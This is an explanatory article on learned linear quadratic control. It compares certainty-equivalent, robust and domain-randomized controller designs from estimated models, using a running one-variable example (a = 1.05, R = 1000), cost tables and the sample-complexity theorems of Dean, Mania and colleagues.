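# Certainty equivalence versus robust synthesis in learned linear control

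## The control problem and the ways to use an estimated model

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a basic problem in control engineering. It asks how to steer a system whose state changes by a linear rule at the lowest average cost, where the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control input. Engineers can compute the exact solution efficiently if they know the linear rule. Often they have only a model fitted to measurements, which is always somewhat wrong.

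An engineer with an estimated model can ignore its error and use the controller that would be optimal if the model were exactly true, which is called certainty equivalence. Alternatively, in robust synthesis, the engineer works out which models the data still allow and chooses the controller with the best worst-case performance over all of them. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which robust synthesis found stabilizing controllers from few data, while certainty equivalence frequently failed to. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) then proved that, once the estimate is accurate enough, certainty equivalence has a better cost guarantee than the one Dean and colleagues had for their robust controller. Much of the later work is about where the boundary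 between these two regimes lies.

### One state variable

Take a system whose state is a single number x, say the deviation of a temperature from its target. At each step

x' = a x + b u + w,

where x' is the next state, u is the input, and w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from step to step. The coefficient a is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step. If a lies between −1 and 1, deviations die out on their own. If a exceeds 1 they grow, and the engineer needs feedback, meaning an input that depends on the measured state.

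The simplest feedback is u = k x with a fixed gain k. It turns the system into x' = (a + bk) x + w, called the closed loop. The variance of the state settles at σ² / (1 − (a + bk)²) if a + bk lies strictly between −1 and 1. Otherwise it never settles and the long-run cost is infinite. A gain that passes this test is stabilizing. With a weight Q on the squared state and a weight R on the squared input, the average cost per step of a stabilizing gain is

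C(k) = σ² (Q + R k²) / (1 − (a + bk)²).

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example used throughout, with a = 1.05, b = 1, unit noise, Q = 1 and R = 1000. Without control, a deviation grows by 5% a step, and the large R penalizes input heavily. Only gains between −2.05 and −0.05 stabilize the system. The gain −1.05 cancels the whole deviation at every step and has a cost of 1,103.5, nearly all of it from the input penalty. The gain −0.06 uses little input but leaves the state with a variance of about 50, and its cost is 231.

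The best gain follows from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future. Suppose that starting from state x adds P x² to all future cost, for some number P still to be found. The input should then minimize

Q x² + R u² + P (a x + u)² + P σ².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −aP/(R + P) · x. Putting this input back into the expression must reproduce P x², apart from the constant noise term, and that condition is the Riccati equation for one variable:

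P = Q + a² P R / (R + P).

With the example's numbers, the Riccati equation becomes P² − 103.5 P − 1000 = 0. Its positive root is P = (103.5 + √14,712.25)/2 ≈ 112.4, so the optimal gain is −1.05 × 112.4 / 1,112.4 ≈ −0.106. Each step's noise adds P σ² to the expected cost, so the average cost is P σ², which is 112.4 here. The formula for C(k) gives the same value, 12.26 / 0.109 ≈ 112.4.

The optimal gain is only 0.056 away from the stability boundary at −0.05 because the objective penalizes input heavily. This small margin makes the example a hard test for any method that relies on an estimate of a.

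### Several state variables

With n state variables and p inputs, x and u become vectors and the coefficients become matrices: x' = A x + B u + w. The cost per step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, averaged over an infinite horizon. The optimal controller is still a fixed linear feedback u = K x, with

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA,

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA.

The system is stable and its cost is finite exactly when all eigenvalues of A + BK are smaller than one in absolute value. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the lowest achievable cost is σ² times the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries.

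A useful solution exists only if some K stabilizes the system. An estimated model can violate this condition even when the true system satisfies it. Mania and colleagues give the example of A = 1 with a tiny B. If the estimate of B is zero, the input has no effect in the model, so the Riccati equation has no solution.

### Estimating the model

To learn A and B, an engineer applies random inputs, records the states that follow, and picks the matrices that best predict each next state x'. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors, ‖x' − Ax − Bu‖².

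In the running example only a is unknown, and the estimate is â = Σ x(x' − u) / Σ x². Its error is

â − a = Σ x w / Σ x².

The numerator sums random terms of either sign, so with N independent experiments it grows only as √N, while the denominator grows as N. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as much data. Suppose each experiment starts at x = 0, runs for ten steps with random inputs of unit variance, and contributes its last step to the fit. The typical error in â is then about 0.04 after 25 experiments, 0.02 after 100 and 0.01 after 400.

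Dean and colleagues proved bounds of this form for the matrix case, using only the last step of each experiment so that the data points are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in B is at most

16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N),

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and of the input. The bound for A is similar, and it is tighter for systems in which inputs and noise move the state strongly in every direction. These constants are far too large to design with. For one state, one input, unit noise and unit inputs, the formula at 95 per cent confidence and N = 100 allows an error in b of about 7, when the typical error is about 0.1. Dean and colleagues accordingly also describe a bootstrap, which refits the model to simulated data and takes the size of the error from the spread of the results. Either way the engineer ends up with an estimate and an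 upper bound ε on its distance from the truth, the model error.

### Certainty equivalence as theorem and as heuristic

The term certainty equivalence comes from economics. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, know of no use of the term before it appeared in the economics literature. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, credit the idea to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil. Simon published *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function* in *Econometrica* in 1956. According to the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, the term is Simon's, although Theil had shown a similar result in 1954. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a planner who maximizes expected utility takes the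 same first action as one who replaces every uncertain quantity with its mean.

Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute* traces Simon's theorem to production planning that the US military funded at Carnegie in the 1950s. The planners needed a rule for monthly output and workforce that someone without mathematical training could recalculate in five minutes. A quadratic cost made such a rule possible because it let planners replace uncertain demand with its expected value.

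The derivation above already shows the theorem for LQR. The noise adds P σ² to the expected cost, and that term does not contain u, so more noise raises the cost without changing the best input. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, make the same argument for matrices. The costs with and without zero-mean noise differ by a constant, so the same controller minimizes both. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the cost increases but the gain does not change. When there are hard limits on the state or input, Chuang and colleagues can guarantee the theorem only for some starting states.

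Control engineers now use the phrase more loosely. In *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) it covers any adaptive algorithm that puts the current best parameter estimate in place of the true parameters. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) presents this as a standard approach to near-optimal design. But an unknown parameter is a different kind of uncertainty from noise, and the theorem does not cover it. Writing the true system in terms of the estimate shows why:

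x' = â x + b̂ u + (a − â) x + (b − b̂) u + w.

The two error terms multiply the state and the input, so the controller changes the size of the disturbance. The argument that the uncertainty only adds a constant therefore no longer holds.

The two errors tend to have opposite effects on the size of the best input. If b has mean b̂ and variance p, the expected square of the next state contains an extra p u², which penalizes large inputs. For a tracking problem with no other penalty on input, DTU Compute's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) give a "cautious" controller that multiplies the certainty-equivalent input by b̂²/(b̂² + p), apart from a correction for correlated errors. Uncertainty about a raises the expected future cost of a large state, so it tends to call for a stronger input.

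Replacing an unknown by its mean is also ambiguous. Van de Water and Willems point out that one can write the same coefficient as a or as c². The mean of c² is not the square of the mean of c, so the two descriptions of one system lead to different controllers.

Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, called the method "heuristic certainty equivalence" because it is generally not optimal when the parameters are estimated. He compared it with a strategy that treated the parameters as random variables spread around their estimates, in 100 simulated runs of a small model with only five earlier observations. With a final target of 0, the average loss was 17.4 for the heuristic and 9.7 for the alternative. With a final target of 10, the heuristic did better, with an average loss of 32.0 against 46.5. Had the true parameters been known, the loss would have been between 5 and 6 in both cases.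 Norman doubted that either strategy would ever dominate the other, and these results support his view.

### Three designs from one estimate

Let θ stand for the unknown entries of A and B, θ̂ for their least-squares estimate, and C(K, θ) for the long-run cost of controller K on system θ. The design methods are then three optimization problems:

- Certainty equivalence minimizes C(K, θ̂) over K. The solution is the Riccati gain of the estimated model, also called the nominal or plug-in controller.
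- Robust synthesis minimizes, over K, the largest value of C(K, θ) for θ in a confidence set G, a region around θ̂ that contains the true system with a stated probability.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average of C(K, θ) over K, with θ drawn at random from a distribution around θ̂. Roboticists use it to carry controllers from simulation to real machines.

In the second problem, Dean and colleagues take G to be all matrices within a fixed distance of the estimate and minimize the worst cost. Fujinami and colleagues use an ellipsoid that is narrower in the directions where the data are more informative, as measured by the Fisher information. They minimize the worst excess cost, the amount by which K's cost exceeds that of the best controller for each θ. They call this version nonstandard and adopt it because it simplifies the analysis. For domain randomization, they draw models uniformly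 from the same ellipsoid. A controller that fails to stabilize any sizeable share of the sampled models has an infinite average cost, so stability is still required.

Suppose that in the running example the estimate is 1.05 and the confidence set runs from 1.00 to 1.10. Solving the three problems, with robust synthesis in its standard form, gives these gains and costs:

| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.00 | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 1.10 |
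|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.106 | 61 | 112 | 1,009 |
| Domain randomization | −0.140 | 79 | 120 | 262 |
| Robust synthesis | −0.195 | 111 | 145 | 216 |

The standard robust design is the optimal controller for a = 1.10, the most unstable model in the set. Minimizing the worst excess cost instead gives a gain of about −0.140, almost exactly the gain that domain randomization gives here. So robust designs can differ considerably in how cautious they are, depending on whether they minimize the worst cost or the worst excess cost.

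In the table, guarding against model error adds 33 to the control cost if the estimate is correct, while ignoring it adds 793 if a is really 1.10. With a slightly larger error, the certainty-equivalent controller would not stabilize the system at all. As data accumulate, the confidence set shrinks and both penalties shrink with it, but not necessarily at the same rate. Which method to prefer depends on those rates and on how much data the engineer needs before they apply.

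## Designing for the worst model in a confidence set

When only one number is unknown, the worst model usually sits at one end of an interval, and the controller with the lowest worst-case cost is easy to find. With unknown matrices, the worst model changes with the controller, and the exact problem belongs to a computationally intractable class. Dean and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound on the worst-case cost. In their procedure, Coarse-ID control, the engineer fits a model by least squares, bounds its error, and solves a convex optimization problem whose solution stabilizes every model within the bounds.

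Control engineers had robust design methods long before 2017, some less conservative than this one. But Dean and colleagues knew of no earlier result that expressed the loss of performance in terms of the size of the model error. Engineers need such a result to work out how much data a given level of performance requires.

### Bounding the error

Dean and colleagues prove a general bound on the error of least squares, but it is too loose to use for design. They also prove a bound that uses the recorded states and inputs. For one state and one input at 95% confidence, this second bound allows each coefficient to be off by 4.9 standard errors, compared with about two for a textbook confidence interval. Both bounds can use only one step of each experiment.

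The bootstrap avoids that restriction because it simulates and refits whole experiments. Dean and colleagues do this 2,000 times, with fresh random inputs and noise, and measure the distance between each new fit and the original one. Their error bound is the 95th percentile of these distances. In their main test system, the bound was about twice the actual error. They support the method with simulations but give no proof for this setting, and they recommend the proven bounds for critical systems.

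Below, ε_A and ε_B stand for the bounds on the errors in the estimates Â and B̂.

### Optimizing over responses

The long-run cost is an awkward function of the gain K because it involves all powers of A + BK. *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis* (2016) introduced system level synthesis, a framework that removes this difficulty by choosing the closed loop's behavior first and then working out the controller.

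Take the one-variable system with a = 1.05 and its optimal gain of −0.106. After a single disturbance of size 1, the state runs through 1, 0.944, 0.891 and so on, while the input runs through −0.106, −0.100, −0.095 and so on. These two sequences are the closed-loop response. In general, let Φx(k) and Φu(k) be the state and input that a unit disturbance produces k steps later. They must obey the system's own rule:

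Φx(1) = I,  Φx(k+1) = A Φx(k) + B Φu(k).

If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average cost per step is

σ² × the sum over k of ‖Q^½ Φx(k)‖² + ‖R^½ Φu(k)‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. So the cost is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear equations. That makes the problem convex, which means that it has no false minima and standard software can solve it.

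The stable responses that satisfy the equations are exactly those that stabilizing controllers can produce, so the search includes every achievable response and no others. *System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) describes how to run the controller. At each step, it compares the new state with its prediction, treats the difference as the latest disturbance, and computes the input from Φu and the recent disturbances.

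### How model error feeds back

Suppose the engineer chooses a response that is correct for the estimated model. On the true system, each new state differs from the prediction by (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u, plus the noise. The controller reacts to this difference as it would to any disturbance. Its reaction changes later states and inputs, which produce further prediction errors.

Define the size of a signal as the square root of its summed squares, and suppose that each round of this loop multiplies the size of the disturbance by at most γ. If γ is below 1, all the rounds together multiply it by at most

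1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The closed loop is then stable by the small-gain theorem. Its cost on the true system is at most 1/(1 − γ)² times its cost on the estimated model.

The engineer does not know the true errors, but the bounds ε_A and ε_B are enough to limit γ, which is at most √2 times the largest amplification from the disturbance to the pair (ε_A x, ε_B u). If only A is uncertain, the factor of √2 is not needed.

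For the one-variable system with a gain of −0.106, the response adds up to 1 + 0.944 + 0.891 + … ≈ 17.8. If the estimate is 1.05 and the error is at most 0.05, γ is 0.05 × 17.8 ≈ 0.89. This is below 1, so the certainty-equivalent gain stabilizes every model from 1.00 to 1.10. However, the resulting upper bound on its cost is about 9,500, far above the true worst-case cost of 1,009.

### The convex program

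Robust synthesis in this form minimizes the ceiling instead of the worst cost:

minimize, over γ between 0 and 1, 1/(1 − γ) × S(γ).

S(γ) is the lowest square root of cost on the estimated model among all responses whose loop amplification is at most γ. A small γ keeps the first factor close to 1 but forces the controller to suppress disturbances strongly, which raises S(γ). For a fixed γ, this minimization is convex, so the engineer only has to add a one-dimensional search over γ.

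Any response that meets the constraints yields a controller that stabilizes every model within the error bounds, even if the solver stops before reaching the optimum. If no response meets them, the problem is infeasible. This must happen, for example, when the bounds allow a system with a > 1 and b = 0, since no controller can stabilize it. A robust controller may exist even when the problem is infeasible, because the amplification test is stricter than necessary.

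The responses are infinitely long, so Dean and colleagues give two versions of the problem that a computer can solve. One cuts the responses off after a fixed number of steps. The other restricts the controller to a fixed gain and uses a somewhat looser bound. This gives a small semidefinite program, a convex problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports solving such programs on a laptop in well under a second.

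### The guarantee

The main theorem compares the robust controller with K⋆, the optimal controller for the true system. It uses one combined quantity,

ζ = (ε_A + ε_B ‖K⋆‖) × Ψ,

where Ψ is the closed-loop sensitivity, the largest factor by which a disturbance can grow on its way to the state when K⋆ controls the true system. The proof has four steps.

1. Apply K⋆ to the estimated model. The feedback argument works equally well with the true and estimated systems exchanged. So if ζ is below 1, K⋆ stabilizes the estimated model, and the square root of its cost there is at most 1/(1 − ζ) times the true optimum.
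2. Check K⋆ against the program's constraint. Its loop amplification on the estimated model is at most γ₀ = √2 ζ/(1 − ζ), which is below 1 whenever ζ is below about 0.41. In that case K⋆ is a feasible choice.
3. The engineer does not know K⋆, but the solver minimizes over a set that contains it. The ceiling of the solver's controller is therefore no higher than that of K⋆. Multiplying the two factors shows that the square root of the robust controller's true cost is at most 1/((1 − γ₀)(1 − ζ)) = 1/(1 − (1 + √2)ζ) times the optimum.
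4. If ζ is at most 1/5, this factor is at most 1 + 5ζ.

The relative excess is thus at most 5ζ, but this bound applies to the square root of the average cost, which Dean and colleagues call the "LQR cost" in their proof. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) states the result for the average cost itself, which is at most (1 + 5ζ)² times the optimum. The relative excess in average cost is then at most 10ζ + 25ζ², so the paper gives the leading factor as 10. At the limit of ζ = 1/5, the theorem allows a controller whose average cost is four times the optimum.

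For small errors, the bound is linear in the model error, so the guaranteed excess shrinks at the same rate as the error, 1/√N. Later work proved faster rates, first for certainty equivalence and then for a robust design.

The sensitivity Ψ largely determines when the guarantee applies. In the one-variable example it is 17.8, so the error in a must be below about 0.011. A 95% confidence interval that narrow requires more than a thousand of the ten-step experiments. If the weight on the input were 1 instead of 1,000, the optimal gain would be −0.66 and the sensitivity only 1.6. An error of 0.12 would then be acceptable, and about ten experiments would be enough.

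Dean and colleagues point out that systems that amplify inputs and noise are hard to control but easy to estimate, because their response stands out from the noise, while heavily damped systems are easy to control but hard to estimate. By their bound, the easiest systems to learn to control lie somewhere in between.

### The three-state experiment

Dean and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated system with three state variables. Each variable grows by 1% a step, leaks 1% of its value to its neighbors, and has its own input:

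| | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To state 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| To state 2 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| To state 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

B is the identity matrix, and the cost weights the squared input 1,000 times as heavily as the squared state. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* presents the same system as an idealized data center with three heat sources, each with its own cooler. It explains that certainty equivalence is risky here because if the estimate of a diagonal entry of A falls below 1, that heat source appears to cool down by itself. The controller may then cool it too little, since the cost penalizes cooling heavily.

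In each of 100 repetitions, Dean and colleagues ran up to 100 simulated experiments, or rollouts, of six steps each, with random inputs and noise of unit variance. They fitted a model to all the steps and designed controllers from it. After 60 rollouts, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in about 80 of the 100 repetitions. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019), a tutorial that covers the same comparison, reports a failure rate of about 10% after 100 rollouts. The robust method's success rate jumped to 100% after a small number of rollouts.

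When the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilize the system, it often had a lower control cost than the robust controller. Using the bootstrap bounds instead of the actual errors raised the robust controllers' cost only modestly. The fixed-gain version had a slightly higher cost than the version with 32-step responses, but the longer responses brought almost no benefit when there were few rollouts.

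The theorem does not explain this success. Because the input and cost matrices are multiples of the identity, the problem splits into three one-variable problems with a = 1.024, 1.010 and 0.996. Their optimal controllers leave about 96 or 97% of a deviation in place at each step, which makes the sensitivity about 32. The guarantee therefore requires an error in A below roughly 0.006. By a rough calculation, the typical error after 100 rollouts is 0.05, so the guarantee would apply only after several thousand. The robust program worked much earlier because it could use stronger feedback than K⋆, while the proof covers only whether K⋆ is feasible.

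The experiment also favors robust synthesis, because the system is slightly unstable and the heavy penalty on input keeps the optimal controller close to the stability boundary. By contrast, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* found certainty equivalence nearly optimal after a single ten-step simulation of a force pushing a unit mass along a line with very little noise. It adds that certainty equivalence seems to work quite well in industrial practice.

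In their 2018 follow-up, Dean and colleagues returned to the three-state system but weighted the state ten times as heavily as the input. Certainty equivalence, their robust method and two other approaches accumulated very similar costs over 500 runs in which the controller kept learning while it operated. With those weights, the optimal controller removes more than 90% of a deviation in one step, so a small model error no longer threatens stability.

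### Infeasibility as a warning

When there is too little data, the robust program is infeasible, and the engineer learns that the uncertainty is too large. The Riccati equation of the estimated model normally still has a solution, but it does not show whether the resulting gain will stabilize the real system.

An engineer who prefers certainty equivalence can keep that controller and still get a warning by applying the amplification test to it with an error bound, as Dean and colleagues note. In the one-variable example, the gain of −0.106 passes for an error bound of 0.05 but fails for 0.06, where γ is 1.07. That gain does fail to stabilize the system if a is 1.11.

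Both checks depend on that bound being correct. If the true system lies outside it, the program can be feasible even though the controller is unstable. With a 95% confidence set, the true system can lie outside in up to one case in twenty.

### Asking only for stability

Dean and colleagues also tested fixing γ at 0.999 instead of searching for the best value. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is then constant and does not affect the choice of controller, so the solver minimizes the cost on the estimated model while requiring the controller to stabilize every model within the bounds. The resulting controllers performed nearly ten times better than those from the full search.

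Mania and colleagues explain that once the model error is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller already satisfies the stability constraint, so the constraint is inactive and the program returns that controller. Most of the excess cost in the original design must therefore have come from the objective, which gave up some performance to lower the upper bound on the worst-case cost, rather than from the stability constraint.

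The table below illustrates this for the one-variable example, with an estimate of 1.05, an error bound of 0.05, and the program restricted to fixed gains. The last column lists the upper bound from the feedback argument for each gain.

| Design | Gain | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 1.10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ fixed at 0.999 | −0.106 | 112 | 1,009 | 9,500 |
| γ fixed at 0.5 | −0.150 | 124 | 241 | 495 |
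| Exact worst case | −0.195 | 145 | 216 | 338 |
| Best γ | −0.247 | 175 | 228 | 314 |

With γ at 0.999, the program returns the certainty-equivalent gain. With the best γ, it returns a gain whose cost is 63 above the optimum if the estimate is correct. The exact worst-case design's cost is only 33 above the optimum, and that design also performs better at a = 1.10. So about half of the extra cost comes from guarding against the worst model, and the other half comes from minimizing a loose upper bound instead of the true worst-case cost.

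The ceiling is loose because the argument assumes that the model error amplifies every disturbance by the largest possible factor. Dean and colleagues note that it is also loose because their analysis uses only the size of the error, ignoring that the error is linear and stays the same from step to step. They expect methods that use these facts to be considerably less conservative.

They could not prove a bound on the data needed when γ is fixed at 0.999, and they left open whether the improvement is particular to the systems they tried. Fixing γ at 0.999 is also dangerous because a controller can be stable and still perform terribly. If the error bound in the example is 0.06, the certainty-equivalent gain now fails the stability test, so the program with γ at 0.999 moves to the nearest gain that passes, −0.110. This barely raises the cost if the estimate is correct. If a is really 1.11,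 the system is barely stable and the cost exceeds 100,000, compared with about 250 for the design with the best γ.

In this example, an intermediate value of γ avoids both extremes. With the error bound at 0.05, fixing γ at 0.5 gives a cost 11 above the optimum if the estimate is correct, and it protects almost as well at a = 1.10 as the designs that target the worst case directly.

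## Why ignoring the model error costs only its square

For the robust controller of Dean and colleagues, the guaranteed excess cost shrinks in proportion to the model error ε. Mania and colleagues proved that for the certainty-equivalent controller it shrinks in proportion to ε², once ε is small enough. The least-squares error falls as 1/√N, where N is the amount of data, so the certainty-equivalent controller's guaranteed excess cost falls as 1/N. Four times as much data therefore cuts it to a quarter, compared with a half for the robust controller.

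Earlier work had proved weaker versions of this result. Fiechter proved a linear bound for certainty equivalence in 1997, assuming that the controller stabilizes the true system. In 2019, Tu and Recht showed that the excess cost is quadratic in the limit of very small errors. Mania and colleagues remark that even a naive Taylor expansion suggests the quadratic rate, but that making this precise had been an open problem since the 1980s.

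The proof bounds the effect of the model error at each step of the design. A model error of order ε changes the Riccati solution P by order ε, which changes the gain by order ε. The gradient of the cost is zero at the optimal gain, so a gain error of order ε raises the cost only by order ε².

### From the model to the gain

In the running example (a = 1.05, b = 1, Q = 1, R = 1000), the Riccati equation is P = Q + a²PR/(R + P). Let L = a + bk⋆ ≈ 0.944 be the share of a deviation that the optimal controller leaves in place at each step. Differentiating both sides with respect to a and solving for the derivative of P gives

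dP/da = 2PL / (1 − L²).

The numerator is the direct effect of a larger a on the next state. The denominator appears because a change in P also changes the value of that next state, which changes P again. These repeated effects add up to 1 + L² + L⁴ + … = 1/(1 − L²), so P becomes more sensitive to a as L gets closer to 1. In the example, dP/da is 212/0.109 ≈ 1,950, so an error of 0.001 in a moves P by about 1.9, or 1.7%.

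The gain is k = −aP/(R + P). An error in a changes k directly and through P. Per unit of error, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through P is −1.65, for a total of −1.75. So if the estimate of a is too low by 0.005, the controller's gain is too weak by about 0.009.

For matrices, Mania and colleagues bound the change in the gain with a short argument about convex functions. For a given state x, the optimal input minimizes uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu), which is a bowl-shaped function of u. Small errors in A, B and P change the slope of the bowl slightly. A bowl with a certain minimum curvature has its lowest point displaced by at most the change in slope divided by that curvature, and R guarantees the curvature. If f(ε) is an upper bound on the error in P, no smaller than ε itself, and R is scaled so that its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1, then

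‖K̂ − K⋆‖ ≤ 7Γ³ f(ε),

where Γ is one plus the largest of the norms of A, B, P and K⋆.

### From the gain to the cost

The last link is an exact identity, which Mania and colleagues take from earlier work by Fazel and colleagues. For any gain K that stabilizes the true system,

C(K) − C(K⋆) = trace[ Σ(K) (K − K⋆)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (K − K⋆) ],

where Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state under K, and P is the Riccati solution of the true system. With one state variable, this becomes

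C(k) − C(k⋆) = σ² (R + b²P)(k − k⋆)² / (1 − (a + bk)²).

A short proof appears in Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. It starts from the dynamic programming step, in which the optimal input K⋆x brings the cost of the current step plus the value of the next state down to xᵀPx. This sum is quadratic in u, so completing the square shows exactly how much any other input adds:

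xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) − xᵀPx = (u − K⋆x)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u − K⋆x).

Suppose we apply u = Kx for a long time and average both sides. In steady state, the average of xᵀPx is the same at one step as at the next, and the noise contributes σ² trace(P) to the next step's value, so the value terms on the left add up to −σ² trace(P), which is minus the optimal cost. The left side is then the excess cost, and the right side is the average in the identity.

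The identity has no term proportional to K − K⋆ because K⋆ minimizes the cost. If the cost had a slope at K⋆, a small change in K would lower it. The optimal cost does have a slope with respect to a, however, so an engineer with a slightly wrong model mispredicts the cost by an amount of order ε, even though the resulting controller's cost exceeds the optimum by only an amount of order ε².

### Small errors in the running example

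The table shows what happens when the true a is 1.05 and the engineer applies the optimal gain for a slightly different estimate. The predicted cost is what the engineer would expect from the estimated model.

| Estimate of a | Gain | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.030 | −0.0720 | 75.2 | 142.0 | 29.6 |
| 1.040 | −0.0888 | 93.3 | 116.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.045 | −0.0974 | 102.8 | 113.3 | 0.9 |
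| 1.050 | −0.1061 | 112.4 | 112.4 | 0 |
| 1.055 | −0.1149 | 122.2 | 113.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.060 | −0.1237 | 132.2 | 114.8 | 2.4 |

With an estimate of 1.045, the prediction is too low by more than 10, but the controller's cost is only 0.9 above the minimum. The identity gives the same figure. The gain is off by 0.00872, R + P is 1,112.4, and the state variance is 10.81, so the excess cost is 10.81 × 1,112.4 × 0.00872² ≈ 0.91.

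If the excess were exactly quadratic, doubling the error would multiply it by 4. Doubling the error from −0.005 to −0.01 multiplies the excess by 4.8, while doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 multiplies the excess by 3.6. The difference comes from Σ(K), which also depends on the gain. A low estimate leads to weak feedback, which lets the state vary more. The variance rises from 9.2 at the optimum to 13.2 for an estimate of 1.04 and 22.9 for 1.03, and becomes infinite at the stability boundary. The quadratic rule therefore works well near the optimum but increasingly underestimates the excess as the estimate falls.

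For very small errors, the excess is about 9.17 × 1,112 × 1.75² × ε², or roughly 31,000 ε². After 400 of the ten-step experiments, the typical error in a is 0.01, so the excess is about 3, or under 3% of the optimal cost.

### Two ways to bound the Riccati solution

With matrices, the difficult part is the first link, from the model to P. No single bound can cover every system, because some estimated models have no P. Mania and colleagues therefore proved two bounds that depend on the system in a way a reader can interpret.

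One proof follows an older argument by Konstantinov and colleagues. The error in P solves an equation X = Φ(X), where Φ depends on the errors in A and B. If those errors are small enough, Φ maps a small ball of matrices into itself and at least halves the distance between any two of them. Applying Φ repeatedly then converges to a single matrix in the ball, which must be the error in P. The radius of the ball is proportional to ε. As in the scalar formula, much of the constant comes from a factor of 1/(1 − γ²), where γ describes how slowly deviations die out under optimal control.

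This bound requires the system to be stabilizable and every deviation to show up in the cost eventually. A stabilizable system may contain parts that the input cannot influence, as long as they settle on their own. For example, a room's heater cannot influence the weather, which also affects the room's temperature.

The other proof is new and more direct. It requires controllability, meaning that some sequence of inputs can take the state from any point to any other. Without noise, xᵀP̂x is the lowest total cost of bringing the estimated system to rest from x, so the cost of any input sequence that does this is an upper bound on it. The proof uses inputs that return the estimated system to the true system's optimal path every few steps. Between these meetings, the two paths differ by order ε, and so do their costs. Swapping the two systems gives the opposite inequality.

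Controllability is the stronger assumption, but it can give a tighter bound. Mania and colleagues consider two state variables that each grow by 1% a step, with one input at full strength and the other at a small strength β. As β approaches zero, the bound from the older argument grows as ε/β⁴, while the new bound, which assumes controllability, grows as ε/β³.

Both are still very loose. In the running example, the new bound on the change in P is about 15,000 times the true change for small errors. The ratio of the two cost weights alone contributes a factor of 1,000.

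Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, found a simpler route that needs only stabilizability. They move along a straight line from the true model to the estimate and track how fast P changes. In the scalar case, with Q = 1, the Riccati equation implies that 1/(1 − L²) is at most P, so the derivative 2PL/(1 − L²) is at most 2P². The rate of change therefore has a limit that depends only on P itself. A differential equation with this maximum rate shows how large P can become, and its solution stays finite over a short enough distance. For matrices, with noise of unit variance, R = I and Q at least I, the resulting bound on the excess cost is

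142 ‖P‖⁸ (‖Â − A‖² + ‖B̂ − B‖²),

where the norms of the errors are root sums of squares, and the errors must be below 1/(54‖P‖⁵). Everything now depends on one quantity, but to a high power. If ‖P‖ is 10, the constant is 14 billion.

### A better rate with worse constants

Put together, the links give the general theorem of Mania and colleagues for a system with p inputs, where p is at most the number of state variables:

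C(K̂) − C(K⋆) ≤ 200 σ² p Γ⁹ τ²/(1 − γ²) × f(ε)².

The numbers τ and γ bound deviations in the optimal closed loop: after t steps, any deviation is at most τγᵗ times its initial size. The theorem applies as long as the right-hand side is below σ².

The running example shows how loose the theorem is. Dividing both cost weights by 1,000 leaves the controller unchanged and makes R = 1. Then Γ is 2.05, τ is 1 and γ is 0.944. Even if f(ε) is the true change in P, rather than one of the bounds above, the theorem covers only errors in a below about 0.0005. The engineer would need about 700,000 experiments to get a 95% confidence interval that narrow, compared with the thousand or more for the robust guarantee. Where the theorem applies, its ceiling is about 140,000 times the actual excess cost. This ceiling is lower than the linear ceiling for the robust controller only when the error in a is less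 than about five millionths.

Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the robust bound depends much more mildly on the properties of the system than the certainty-equivalence bound does, and holds for larger errors. They conclude that the faster rate involves a tradeoff and that at moderate levels of uncertainty "being robust to model uncertainty is important". They compare this tradeoff to one in stochastic gradient descent, a standard optimization method. If the objective has enough curvature, a suitable choice of step sizes improves the method's error after T steps from order 1/√T to order 1/T, but the faster version is sensitive to poor estimates of the problem's parameters.

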